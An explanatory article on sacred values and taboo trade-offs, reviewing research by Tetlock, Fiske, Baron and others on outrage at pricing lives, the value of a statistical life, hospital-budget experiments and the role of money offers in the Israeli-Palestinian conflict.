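# Taboo trade-offs and outrage at pricing lives, from hospital budgets to the risk of human extinction from AI

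## What sacred values and taboo trade-offs are

A taboo trade-off is a choice or comparison that weighs something a community regards as beyond price, such as a human life, against something ordinary, such as money. Psychologists began studying taboo trade-offs under that name in the 1990s, partly because people surveyed about the price of lakes and forests kept refusing to name one. Hospitals, car makers, regulators and military planners all have to decide how much money to spend, or how much danger to accept, when lives are at stake, and those who put the calculation in writing risk public anger. People who ask what risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) now face anger too, though it may have other causes.

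Suppose one couple sells a car to a stranger for $20,000, and another couple sells a baby to a stranger for the same amount. In each case both sides agree on the price and expect to gain, yet only the sale of the baby offends. Worry about the child explains some of this, but most of the objection would go away if the couple gave the same baby to the same stranger through a free adoption, so charging a price seems to do damage in itself.

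### Sacred values and protected values

The usual definition of a sacred value comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's group. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a value that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that members may not compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. A sacred value need not be religious. The paper's examples range from a fundamentalist's faith in God to a libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy.

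Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a related idea through the study of decisions. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, describe protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. Researchers usually test for these values with a survey question about some harm, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, list three possible answers: the respondent does not oppose the harm, would accept it for a large enough benefit, or would not accept it for any benefit. Anyone who picks the last answer holds a protected value on that matter. Such answers are common. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, gave 50 students a two-answer version covering 13 situations. Ninety percent said that no benefit could justify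 a manufacturer dumping its trash in a local river, and 28% said the same of eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins. The average was 57%.

In economic terms, no amount of money can substitute for a protected good, so its monetary value is infinite. This makes an ordinary cost-benefit calculation unworkable, because if one respondent gives a forest infinite value, the average across all respondents is infinite too.

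Baron explains a protected value as a rule about acts, more than a very strong preference about outcomes. People who hold a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. Some people with protected values would refuse to open a dam if doing so would wipe out two species of fish but save twenty downstream. Tetlock instead studies what a community does to a member who breaks the rule and what that member does to regain standing. Both groups study what people profess. Tetlock and colleagues grant that people's actual choices may contradict it, and Baron and Leshner point out that people will cross a street, at some risk to life, to pick up a large check.

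### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock classifies trade-offs by the kinds of values on each side. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays a gardener. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when someone pays a stranger for a kidney. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) cite the kind of dilemma that people in some West African cultures like to debate because it has no satisfactory answer. A canoe tips over with a man's mother, wife and daughter aboard, and he can rescue only one.

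Observers tend to accept a tragic choice more readily than a taboo one, so it matters who describes the choice. If a health official refuses to pay for a very expensive drug, one person might say the official traded a patient for money, while another might say the official traded some patients' lives for others', because the money will treat other patients. Iliev and colleagues call this kind of redescription a straightforward way to make a taboo trade-off more acceptable.

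What people consider taboo also varies with their politics. In pilot research that Fiske and Tetlock report, libertarians were less offended than conservative Republicans, liberal Democrats or radical socialists by proposals to buy and sell votes and body organs. Radical socialists were much more offended than the other groups by ordinary market dealings.

### Four kinds of relationship

Alan Fiske, a psychologist and anthropologist, has a theory of social life that may explain why a kidney differs from an afternoon of a gardener's work. He holds that people build their relationships from four basic models, any of which can apply to a meal.

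- **Communal sharing:** members of a group hold things in common and keep no accounts. A grown child who asked for the check after a mother's Thanksgiving dinner would hurt her.
- **Authority ranking:** people order themselves by rank. A guest at a president's state dinner may feel beholden, but does not invite the president back.
- **Equality matching:** people keep a balance. After dinner at a colleague's house, you owe a dinner.
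- **Market pricing:** people deal in ratios such as prices, wages and rents. In a restaurant, a hug will not settle the bill.

The models differ in how much arithmetic they allow. Under communal sharing, people distinguish only members from non-members, and under authority ranking, only higher from lower. Under equality matching they can add and subtract, so the members of a car pool can work out that someone is two drives behind. But they have no accepted way to answer a newcomer who proposes that, because her car is a Mercedes, she should drive every eighth time when the others drive every fifth. She is asking them to value a ride in her car at eight-fifths of a ride in theirs, and people can use ratios like that only under market pricing.

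Fiske and Tetlock propose that a trade-off offends when someone assesses a thing that belongs under one model in the terms of another. They expect the offence to grow with the distance between the models, which they order from communal sharing through authority ranking and equality matching to market pricing. Market pricing therefore offends most when applied to things under communal sharing, such as children, bodies and basic needs. It looks like corruption when applied to authority, as when an official takes a bribe, and more like bad manners when applied to equal turns. Direction also matters, since you can buy a birthday present to give away but cannot decently sell one you have received. Among the Moose of Burkina Faso, mourners may buy a goat for a funeral offering, but the officiants who keep the live animal must not sell it. On this account, the $20,000 moves the baby out of communal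 sharing, while a free adoption does not.

The account is mostly theory, supported by ethnography, invented examples and some pilot data, and its ordering is offered as a general tendency with exceptions. An outsider cannot use it to predict what a given people will hold taboo, because each culture decides which model covers which things. Nineteenth-century West Africans, for example, priced slaves and wives in brass rods but found it bizarre to ask the price of a millet field. Some objections to markets also evidently come from worry about exploitation rather than from the crossing of models. Tetlock and two co-workers suspected that American liberals disliked markets in organs and babies partly because poor people might sell out of desperation. When the researchers assured participants that everyone involved was reasonably well off, outrage fell only a little.

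### Hard comparisons and forbidden ones

A comparison can be very hard to make without being shameful to attempt. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. People would not think less of someone for weighing the two, but neither seems better. They do not seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better legal career would then have to beat the musical one, and it does not appear to. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* covers a long dispute over whether the difficulty comes from the options or from vague language.

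Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that people must believe companionship and money cannot be compared in order to have companionship. On this view, those who would put a price on it show that they are incapable of that kind of relationship, not that they have miscalculated. The idea, which Tetlock and colleagues summarize as "To compare is to destroy," is called constitutive incommensurability because refusing the comparison is part of what makes the relationship what it is.

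Taboo trade-offs may not feel difficult. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner proposed that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because the person rules the trade out and has nothing left to weigh. In their two experiments, difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns, as they had predicted.

Raz also distinguished direct from indirect exchanges. People who would never take cash to end a friendship will move to a distant city for a better-paid job and lose friends as a result, and no one calls them traitors. The job is one part of a life, which a person may balance against other parts, whereas taking cash to end a friendship shows how the person regards the friend.

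Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, disputes Raz's argument that friendship and money cannot be compared in value. Raz argues that a true friend cannot think the friendship worth less than money, or worth the same. Nor can the friend think it worth more, because then paying money to gain a friendship should seem a good bargain, and it does not. Chang replies that a person who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar has surely not stopped being a friend. Incomparability also applies equally to both sides, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable cannot by itself express a high regard for friendship. Chang suggests that people refuse to buy friends largely because friendship has to grow; a rich and lonely person who could trade a yacht for a shared past with a friend might gladly do it. Chang proposes instead that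 a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning that it stays better however much money is added.

Raz and Chang disagree about what a comparison reveals about the person who makes it. Raz thinks people who rank money above friends are incapable of having friends, but he doesn't accuse them of a mistake or a wrong. Chang thinks that being willing to give up a friend for a box of Cracker Jacks shows that someone does not know what friendship is, but that having an opinion about how the two compare does not. Chang gives the better account of friendship, but the psychologists need only claim that many people treat the comparison itself as a betrayal and, unlike Raz, blame whoever makes it.

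### Outrage, cleansing and the contaminating thought

Tetlock and colleagues developed that claim into the sacred-value-protection model. Much research on judgement treats people as amateur scientists looking for accurate beliefs, or amateur economists looking for the best deal. The model adds the amateur moralist or theologian, who tries to keep sacred values uncontaminated by ordinary ones.

People in that role defend sacred values in two ways. They respond to someone else's breach with moral outrage, which combines harsh judgements of the person's character, anger or contempt, and a wish to punish both the person and any bystanders who fail to punish. They respond to their own lapses with moral cleansing, which means doing something that reaffirms the value. In the experiments of 2000, people who had evaluated forbidden trades were later more willing to sign up as organ donors.

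The model's most distinctive prediction is that even briefly considering a taboo trade-off before rejecting it makes a person feel tainted and provokes outrage from observers. The longer the person considers it, the stronger both reactions are, even if they finally choose the sacred value. The model also differs from older theories of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their acts and beliefs clash. In one such theory, almost any boost to self-esteem relieves the discomfort, whereas Tetlock and colleagues expect people to repair the particular value that was threatened. They leave open whether voicing outrage is enough or whether people will also go on to cleanse themselves.

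In real disputes, the taboo account fits well when an official weighs a life against money, chooses the life and still draws anger. If the anger fades once the official produces a better estimate or asks the people at risk for their consent, it probably had another cause.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments routinely compare lives with money, and many use a figure called the value of a statistical life. This is the total that a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death.

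Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from a pollutant in the coming year, so one death is expected. If each person would pay $100 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. A regulator who accepts this figure would favour a rule that removes the pollutant for $4 million and oppose one that costs $15 million, other benefits aside.

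The $10 million figure scales up what people in the example pay to avoid a tiny risk. It doesn't measure what they would accept in exchange for certain death, and most of them would refuse any sum. The expected number of deaths is an average. With these numbers, there is about a 37% chance that the pollutant would have killed no one that year and about a 26% chance that it would have killed two or more.

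A statistical life is therefore one that nobody can name before the event, and often not after it either. An identified life belongs to a particular person in known danger, such as a miner trapped underground. A public that would pay almost anything to dig out the miner may balk at a cheaper safety rule that would save more miners over ten years. Refusing to pay for the rescue looks like directly exchanging that person for money. Spending or saving money on small risks is an indirect trade, like taking the distant job in Raz's example, and people make it without feeling they have sold anything. Chang notes that many workers accept higher pay for exposure to a known carcinogen, though most would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. Economists use such wage differences to estimate the value of a statistical life, which puts an explicit price on a trade that people usually make without stating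 one.

Fiske and Tetlock expect officials to hide the prices they put on lives, because limited resources force them to trade money against lives and admitting it can end a career. One reassurance they cite is that the US workplace-safety agency "would never put a price tag on life." Officials can also delay the decision or pass it to others, and people do this even when no money is involved. In an experiment by Tetlock and a co-worker, participants played drug regulators deciding on an anticlotting drug that would save 300, 600 or 900 people and, in some versions, kill 100 or 300 others through side-effects. Nobody could know beforehand who would live or die. When participants were publicly accountable for approving a drug that would kill some people and save more, many tried to postpone the decision for a year or refer it to a fictitious Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis, even though the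 researchers had told them that the chance of finding a harmless substitute in that time was virtually zero.

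## The hospital director who weighed a child's life against a million dollars

Officials who put off such decisions may be right about how the public would react. In two experiments, Tetlock and colleagues measured how people judge someone who sells, or merely thinks about selling, something others hold sacred. In Experiment 1, activists from four political camps rated a list of sales. In the better-known Experiment 2, participants judged a fictional hospital director who had to choose between a sick child and the hospital's budget, and their judgment depended partly on how long he took to decide.

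### Which sales offend whom

The researchers recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The groups included the Libertarian Party, the Republicans, the Democrats, the Socialist Workers Party and the Spartacist Youth League. The researchers classified students by their views as well as their membership. Libertarians, for example, had to reject any state role in redistributing income and any state interference in abortion, marijuana use or consensual sex. These criteria left 12 libertarians, 30 conservatives, 34 liberals and 14 Marxist socialists.

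Each student judged five routine purchases (food, a house, a cleaner, a doctor's care and a lawyer's defence) and nine that the researchers chose because Americans could not legally make them. The nine included organs for transplant, adoption rights for orphans, votes, sex, and a stand-in to serve the buyer's jail sentence or military draft. On 7-point scales, the students rated how angry or upset each deal made them and how cruel, irrational or crazy they thought anyone who would permit it. They also said how they would feel about a student representative who refused to oppose funding for a campus group that had invited a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights. That question measured the wish to punish people who merely tolerate such deals. The researchers combined the answers into one outrage score.

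Taboo sales averaged 4.48 and routine purchases 2.68. The political groups differed much as they had in the pilot research that Fiske and Tetlock reported, with libertarians showing "scarcely a flicker of annoyance" at the taboo sales. Liberals also objected more than conservatives did to paying doctors and lawyers.

The libertarians were calm partly because of how the researchers chose them, since a student who rejects all state interference in consensual sex is unlikely to be outraged by prostitution. There were also only 12 of them. Libertarians do have something of their own to protect, though, and in written comments they directed most of their anger at "moral busy bodies" who invent injuries to third parties to justify new restrictions. Taboos also shift over time. Americans stopped accepting paid substitutes for military service between the Civil War and the First World War, so a student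 in the 1860s might have put that item on the routine list.

### One liver, or a million dollars

In Experiment 2, each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story, with about 28 people per version. Robert directs health care management at a major hospital. In the taboo versions, he can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, but the operation will cost the hospital $1,000,000. The hospital could instead spend the money on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, the hospital has one liver that both Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy need, and the story doesn't mention money.

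The researchers then varied whether Robert sees the decision as easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it only after much time and thought. They also varied whether he saves Johnny.

The outrage score combines participants' ratings of the decision, on scales such as bad to good and moral to immoral, with ratings of their own disgust. The punishment score combines three more items: whether Robert should lose his job, whether he should face punishment, and whether the participant would end a friendship with him. Both scores run from 1 to 7, and higher means harsher.

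| Trade-off | Robert chooses | How he decides | Outrage | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Other hospital needs | Slowly | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Taboo | Other hospital needs | Quickly | 5.14 | 3.35 |
| Taboo | Johnny | Slowly | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Taboo | Johnny | Quickly | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| Tragic | The other boy | Slowly | 3.33 | 2.24 |
| Tragic | The other boy | Quickly | 4.31 | 3.37 |
| Tragic | Johnny | Slowly | 3.05 | 1.92 |
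| Tragic | Johnny | Quickly | 4.43 | 3.29 |

When Robert faced the taboo trade-off, outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. When he faced the tragic trade-off, outrage was nearly the same whichever boy he saved, averaging 3.72 for Johnny and 3.81 for the other boy.

Taking longer to decide had opposite effects in the two kinds of story. When Robert weighed a child's life against money, outrage averaged 4.48 if he decided slowly and 3.23 if he decided quickly. When he chose which of two boys would live, it averaged 3.18 if he was slow and 4.37 if he was quick. Tetlock and colleagues think participants reasoned that anyone who thinks for that long about the dollar value of a child's life is morally suspect, but that thinking for a long time about which boy will live shows respect for the seriousness of the choice.

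Punishment scores were lower but followed much the same pattern. The highest, 4.13, was for Robert when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. That is about the middle of the scale, so even then participants were on average undecided about punishing him.

### Anger that needs no taboo

A taboo on pricing lives is only one possible explanation for the large gap between 5.41 and 2.45. When Robert keeps the million dollars, a child dies who could have lived, whereas when he has one liver for two boys, one of them dies whatever he does. People with no objection to pricing lives could still condemn him for the avoidable death. At the $10 million per statistical life in the earlier pollution example, a regulator who weighed costs against benefits would tell Robert to spend the $1 million to save the boy.

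If the million dollars would save other patients, as with the health official and the expensive drug, the choice would become a tragic one, and the calculation could favor the opposite decision. The researchers didn't tell participants how many patients the money would save, so one could picture three other children and another could picture pay rises. A participant who pictured pay rises may have distrusted the hospital's priorities without objecting to weighing a life against money. To separate these reactions, the researchers would have had to tell some participants how many patients the equipment would save.

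This problem is much smaller in the stories where Robert pays for the transplant, because Johnny lives and nobody else visibly dies. In those stories, outrage was 3.43 when Robert had hesitated and 1.51 when he had not. This is the best evidence in the experiment for the taboo account, since Robert did the right thing both times. Most of the effect of slowness also comes from these stories. When Robert kept the money, outrage differed by only 0.57 between the slow and quick versions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

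Still, "outrage" is a strong word for a score of 3.43, which is below the middle of the scale and close to the scores Robert received when he took a long time to choose between two boys. Participants thought less of Robert when he hesitated, but on average they did not think badly of him.

### What observers infer from speed

People may think less of Robert for hesitating even if they don't believe that the thought itself contaminates him. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) proposed that observers infer a person's motives from how fast they decide. It compares a decision to a tug-of-war, which ends quickly if one motive is much stronger than the other and drags on if they are nearly equal. A quick decision therefore suggests that the person was certain and had one dominant motive, good or bad, while a slow one suggests mixed motives.

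In their first experiment, 119 people read about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash in a parking lot. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate deliberated. Participants judged Justin's character to be worse than Nate's when both men kept the money, and better when both handed the wallet in.

The second experiment involved a trade that nearly everyone would call taboo. Pamela, who struggles to support two children, works for a wealthy man whose interest in her son makes her uneasy. He offers to adopt the boy and triple her salary. Among 553 undergraduates, those who read that Pamela accepted after three seconds judged her more harshly than those who read that she accepted after three days, so considering a taboo trade for longer does not always make a person look worse. When she refused, participants slightly preferred the quick refusal, but the difference was not statistically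 significant by the usual standard.

Critcher and colleagues then returned to Robert, giving 181 Cornell undergraduates the story in which he lets Johnny die. They kept the original wording for a slow or a quick decision and the original three punishment items, but used a 9-point scale. The result reversed, with participants punishing Robert more when he had denied the transplant quickly (4.15) than when he had agonized over it (3.39).

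In another version, each participant compared a quick hospital director with a slow one and rated the moral character of each, with higher scores for better character. When both let the child die, the quick director scored 5.19 and the slow one 6.13. When both saved him, the quick director scored 7.21 and the slow one 6.98.

Critcher and colleagues conclude that the original finding was most likely an anomaly, and they are probably right about the case where Robert chooses the money. Their replication had about 90 people in each group, compared with about 28 in the 2000 study, and the comparison of two directors and the story of Pamela both support their conclusion. The 2000 evidence for this case was also weak, because only the punishment scores clearly differed between a slow and a quick decision to keep the money.

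Across the studies, observers thought somewhat less of Robert if he hesitated before saving the child, though the effect was small in the newer data. On the taboo account, they object that he spent too long comparing a boy with a budget, while on the account of Critcher and colleagues, his hesitation shows that he was tempted and nearly chose the money. This result can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they make different predictions about how observers judge Robert when he refuses the transplant, and there the newer evidence favours temptation.

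The original wording made it harder to separate the effects of delay and doubt, because Robert was always either slow and torn or quick and sure. A version in which the director took three weeks because he was waiting for a surgeon's report would better test whether time spent on the question does any damage.

Critcher and colleagues do not extend their account to tragic choices, because it works only where observers can tell the moral option from the immoral one. They also did not rerun the story of two boys, and no direct replication of it appears to exist. The finding that deliberation improves people's opinion of a tragic choice is plausible, as was the finding that reversed, but it rests on the original participants.

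Judging people by how they decide can also be unfair. A person may decide slowly because the moral stakes are not yet clear to them, and Critcher and colleagues suspect that people who made up their minds long ago about an issue such as abortion are too suspicious of anyone who still needs to think. *To know or not to know?* (2015) reports a related mistake in social dilemmas, where people can gain at others' expense. Observers thought that people who looked at the payoffs before choosing were much more selfish than they actually were. If the same holds for hospital directors, some of those who ask for the figures are only being careful.

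### Volunteering afterwards

Both experiments also tested for moral cleansing. In Experiment 1, the researchers asked students how willing they were to help fight a fictitious ballot proposition to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half the students answered before they judged the list of sales and half afterwards. Among liberals, willingness averaged 4.35 before and 5.68 after, and among conservatives 4.48 before and 5.46 after. The order made almost no difference to libertarians, who thought baby auctions were a good idea, or to Marxists, who disliked even many ordinary purchases. With all four groups combined, order had no significant effect, so this experiment's evidence for moral cleansing comes from the 64 liberals and conservatives.

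In Experiment 2, participants said how willing they were to give time to a city campaign to increase organ donations. Willingness averaged 4.88 among those who had read about a choice between money and a child, and 4.06 among those who had read about a choice between two boys. It was highest, at 5.33, among those who had read that Robert took a long time to decide how to spend a million dollars, and whether he saved Johnny made little difference.

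Tetlock and colleagues see two possible explanations. Participants may have felt soiled by what they read and tried to feel clean again. Or they may have responded sensibly to a problem they had just learned about from the questions, which was a campaign to sell babies in one experiment and a lack of organs in the other.

The practical explanation does not fully fit Experiment 2. The story of two boys also mentions the shortage of donors, and in it a child dies because of the shortage whatever Robert does. If participants had simply wanted more livers for sick children, they should have volunteered at least as readily after reading it. The researchers suggest combining the two explanations. When Robert lingered and then saved Johnny, participants may have felt it had been a close call and the next child might not be so lucky, so they offered to help make such choices rarer.

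The effects were modest, accounting for 8% of the variation in willingness in Experiment 1 (excluding libertarians and Marxists) and 7% in Experiment 2. Participants only stated an intention, and nobody checked whether they turned up. They had also done nothing that called for repair, since they only read about other people's deals.

The effect was larger when participants made the decision themselves. In another experiment in the same paper, people played insurance agents, set a price for fire cover in a high-risk neighbourhood, and then learned that its residents were mostly Black. Liberals who had charged for the risk became keener to attend a rally for racial equality and Black cultural events, and the effect accounted for 21% of the variation. They were just as keen after being given a chance to lower the price, so correcting the mistake did not seem to be enough.

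The same liberals were also somewhat more willing to help look for a missing student, which has nothing to do with race or insurance. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the view that any good deed will do over the view that people repair the particular value that was threatened. Neither the volunteering results nor the ratings by political camp appear to have been directly replicated.

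## When people give up a sacred value and when offers make them angrier

The participants who judged Robert did not have to give up anything themselves. When researchers ask people about their own sacred values, many allow exceptions, particularly if the harm is small or unlikely, or if refusing would lead to other deaths. But in studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, people who held an issue sacred became angrier when a proposed compromise included money.

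### Looking for exceptions

Baron suspected that many people call a value absolute because they have never looked for exceptions. For example, they might say nothing could justify cutting down a pristine rainforest because they haven't thought of a possible cure for malaria. To test this, Baron and Leshner went back to the 50 students who had judged 13 situations and asked them to imagine benefits that would make each forbidden act acceptable. The students could think of such benefits for 53% of their protected values. They did so most often for tuna fishing that kills dolphins (79%) and least often for a water system with lead pipes (39%). Even so, they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

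A later experiment with 63 people included a comparison group. Some participants looked for exceptions to four of their eight answers. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those four items and went from 46% to 47% on the others. People apparently look for exceptions only when asked, and finding one does not make them doubt their other absolute answers.

Most of the exceptions were trades of like for like, such as lives for lives or species for species. Baron and Leshner caution that they may have prompted these exceptions, because earlier in the questionnaire they had asked about such trades, including a vaccine that would kill 100 children and save 1,000.

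Researchers let another 50 people answer that an act was acceptable to save a life, or that it was wrong as a rule but allowed exceptions. In 38% of cases, these people still said they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable.

### Small risks and large numbers

Someone who puts infinite value on a species should refuse even a small risk to it, because a small fraction of infinity is still infinite. Over many decisions, a government whose policy is to accept a 10% chance of wiping out a species will wipe one out about one time in ten.

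Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as a US regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches in one eater per million to the extinction of several wild species. The possible benefits were cheaper wheat in the United States, more grain for countries that lacked it, or half as much child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each pairing of a harm with a benefit, participants rated 16 combinations of probabilities and then said whether the harm was acceptable at all. The researchers counted a value as protected if the participant would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then.

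The table gives the share of cases in which participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Protected value | No protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held." People with such values were much more cautious at every level of risk, but in 43% of cases they approved a wheat that carried a risk they had called unacceptable. They may have treated one in ten million as zero, which would mean they were careless about probability rather than about their values. To test this, Baron and Leshner ran another experiment with 52 people that also varied the number of harmful events from 1 to 125. Participants with protected values accepted a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of a single event more than half the time.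 They became less willing as the number of events rose, by about as much as they did for values they did not protect.

That last result does not fit well with Baron and Spranca's theory that people ignore quantity because a protected value is a rule about acts. In 1996, Lim and Baron tested this more directly by asking students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States to judge 20 actions, such as logging old-growth forest and exporting toxic waste. In 55% of answers, students said the action should not be allowed under any circumstances. Of those who gave that answer, 36% agreed that it would be worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 50% of those who opposed the action but would accept it for a large enough benefit. The absolute opponents were also angrier, averaging 4.29 on a 7-point scale against 3.25, so caring less does not explain why fewer of them thought the number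 of people mattered.

The gap is modest, though, and half of the ordinary opponents also did not agree that twice as many would be worse. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports only a weak link between holding protected values and not caring about the number of acts. People neglect quantity in everyday matters too. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a survey on car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. Wording also matters. *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarizes experiments by Bartels and Medin in which the usual pattern reversed once the researchers drew attention to net benefits.

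### Describing the trade differently

Officials can seldom reduce the chance of harm to one in ten million, but they can describe the trade differently, as in the earlier example of the expensive drug. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reviewed evidence that this often works, whether the new description makes the trade look tragic or merely routine.

Tetlock's best-known example concerns markets in organs and adoption rights. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, 90% of those surveyed opposed such markets. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. Tetlock then asked whether they would still object if the poor received vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income, and every non-market method had failed. Opposition fell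 to 60%, which means about a third of the opponents dropped their objection.

Vouchers and a guaranteed income only ease the worry about exploitation, while the third condition makes people choose between allowing a market and letting someone die. Because the three were presented together, nobody can tell which one persuaded people. Scientific American gives a clearer example from Tetlock's research, in which people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when they hear that it is the only way to prevent deaths.

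Surveys by other researchers suggest that people care about both saving lives and the form of payment. In a survey of more than 2,500 Americans, summarized for the Cato Institute, support for compensating kidney donors rose with the number of extra transplants it would bring. Few respondents supported a system in which patients had to pay, and many thought a free market would exploit the poor. Robertson, Yokum and Wright (2014) found that people expected a regulated organ market to work but had deep moral objections to it, and only 16% supported it.

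Speakers can also lose support by explaining their position carefully. In another of Tetlock's studies, pro-choice, pro-life and ambivalent students judged politicians who defended a position on abortion. Some politicians denied that any trade-off existed, and others acknowledged one and discussed the strongest considerations on each side. The more complex the explanation, the less the politician's own side trusted and respected him, which Tetlock calls the "traitor" effect. The other side gave him little credit for the complexity, and only the ambivalent students preferred it.

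Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argue that participants in much of the earlier research had little at stake. As the stakes rise, they argue, people must become less deferential to sacred values because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. A value can therefore be pseudo-sacred, meaning that people profess it as absolute but trade it away when honouring it requires giving up too much. Every limited budget implies what economists call a shadow price. A government that turns down a $20 million road barrier expected to save two lives has in effect valued each life at less than $10 million. Tetlock and his colleagues expect politicians to blame one another for these hidden prices, and suspect that moral absolutes may still be essential to holding a society together.

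### Offers of money in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, doubted that surveys of American undergraduates could settle the matter. They surveyed three groups living in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with the Islamist movement Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question, and some said that no benefit to their people could ever justify them. These people, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

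Each participant read about a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states. A third, chosen at random, read only the compromise, another third read the same deal with a material incentive added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group had two sets of deals, and one set for each group is below.

| Group | Compromise | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
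|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
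| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

When the deal included an incentive, participants who were not absolutists were less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, the incentive increased both anger and support for violent opposition. This contrast appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted like the other absolutists.

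Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters, although the drop in their average support for violence was just short of statistical significance. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out successfully, so greater confidence probably does not explain the change.

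Instead of money, one of the deals offered to settlers promised that Israelis would live in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism. This offer made absolutists angrier too. Peace saves lives, so under Tetlock's account we would expect settlers to see a tragic trade-off of land against lives and be less outraged. Perhaps they did not believe the promise, or saw it as another attempt to buy them, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

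*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) also reports that material offers backfire and symbolic concessions help. Atran later described similar results from other countries. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as saying that incentives can increase stated willingness to use violence even over issues that originally had no religious meaning, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability.

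### Bargaining postures or real commitments

A negotiator who calls something non-negotiable may only want a better offer. Ginges and colleagues interviewed two men in 2006 who sounded at least partly open to a bargain. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said that if Israel apologized for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state. If an apology can open negotiations over the right of return, that right is presumably negotiable to some degree.

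But bargaining explains the survey results poorly. Someone holding out for a higher price should be less angry when the price goes up, as the participants who were not absolutists were. And if the absolutists were exaggerating their anger in the hope that leaders would read the results and demand more, it is hard to see why a concession that offered no money would calm them. Lim and Baron also asked their students whether it was all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Those with protected values agreed a little more often overall (50% against 43%), but less often for nearly half of the actions. Lim and Baron concluded that posturing could not be the only source of absolute answers.

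The other reading is that these are real commitments, which people will compromise only for the sake of another sacred value. This fits the symbolic concessions and the exceptions that exchanged lives for lives well, but "only" is probably too strong. Ritov and Baron found that some people who would not sacrifice a protected value for a gain would do so more readily to prevent a loss. Participants in the wheat experiment sometimes approved a harm they had ruled out, though the published figures combine cheaper wheat with less child malnutrition, so they may have approved it mainly to help hungry children. But Tanner and Medin found that people with strong protected values were unaffected by how the options were framed, which suggests that some of these commitments are firm.

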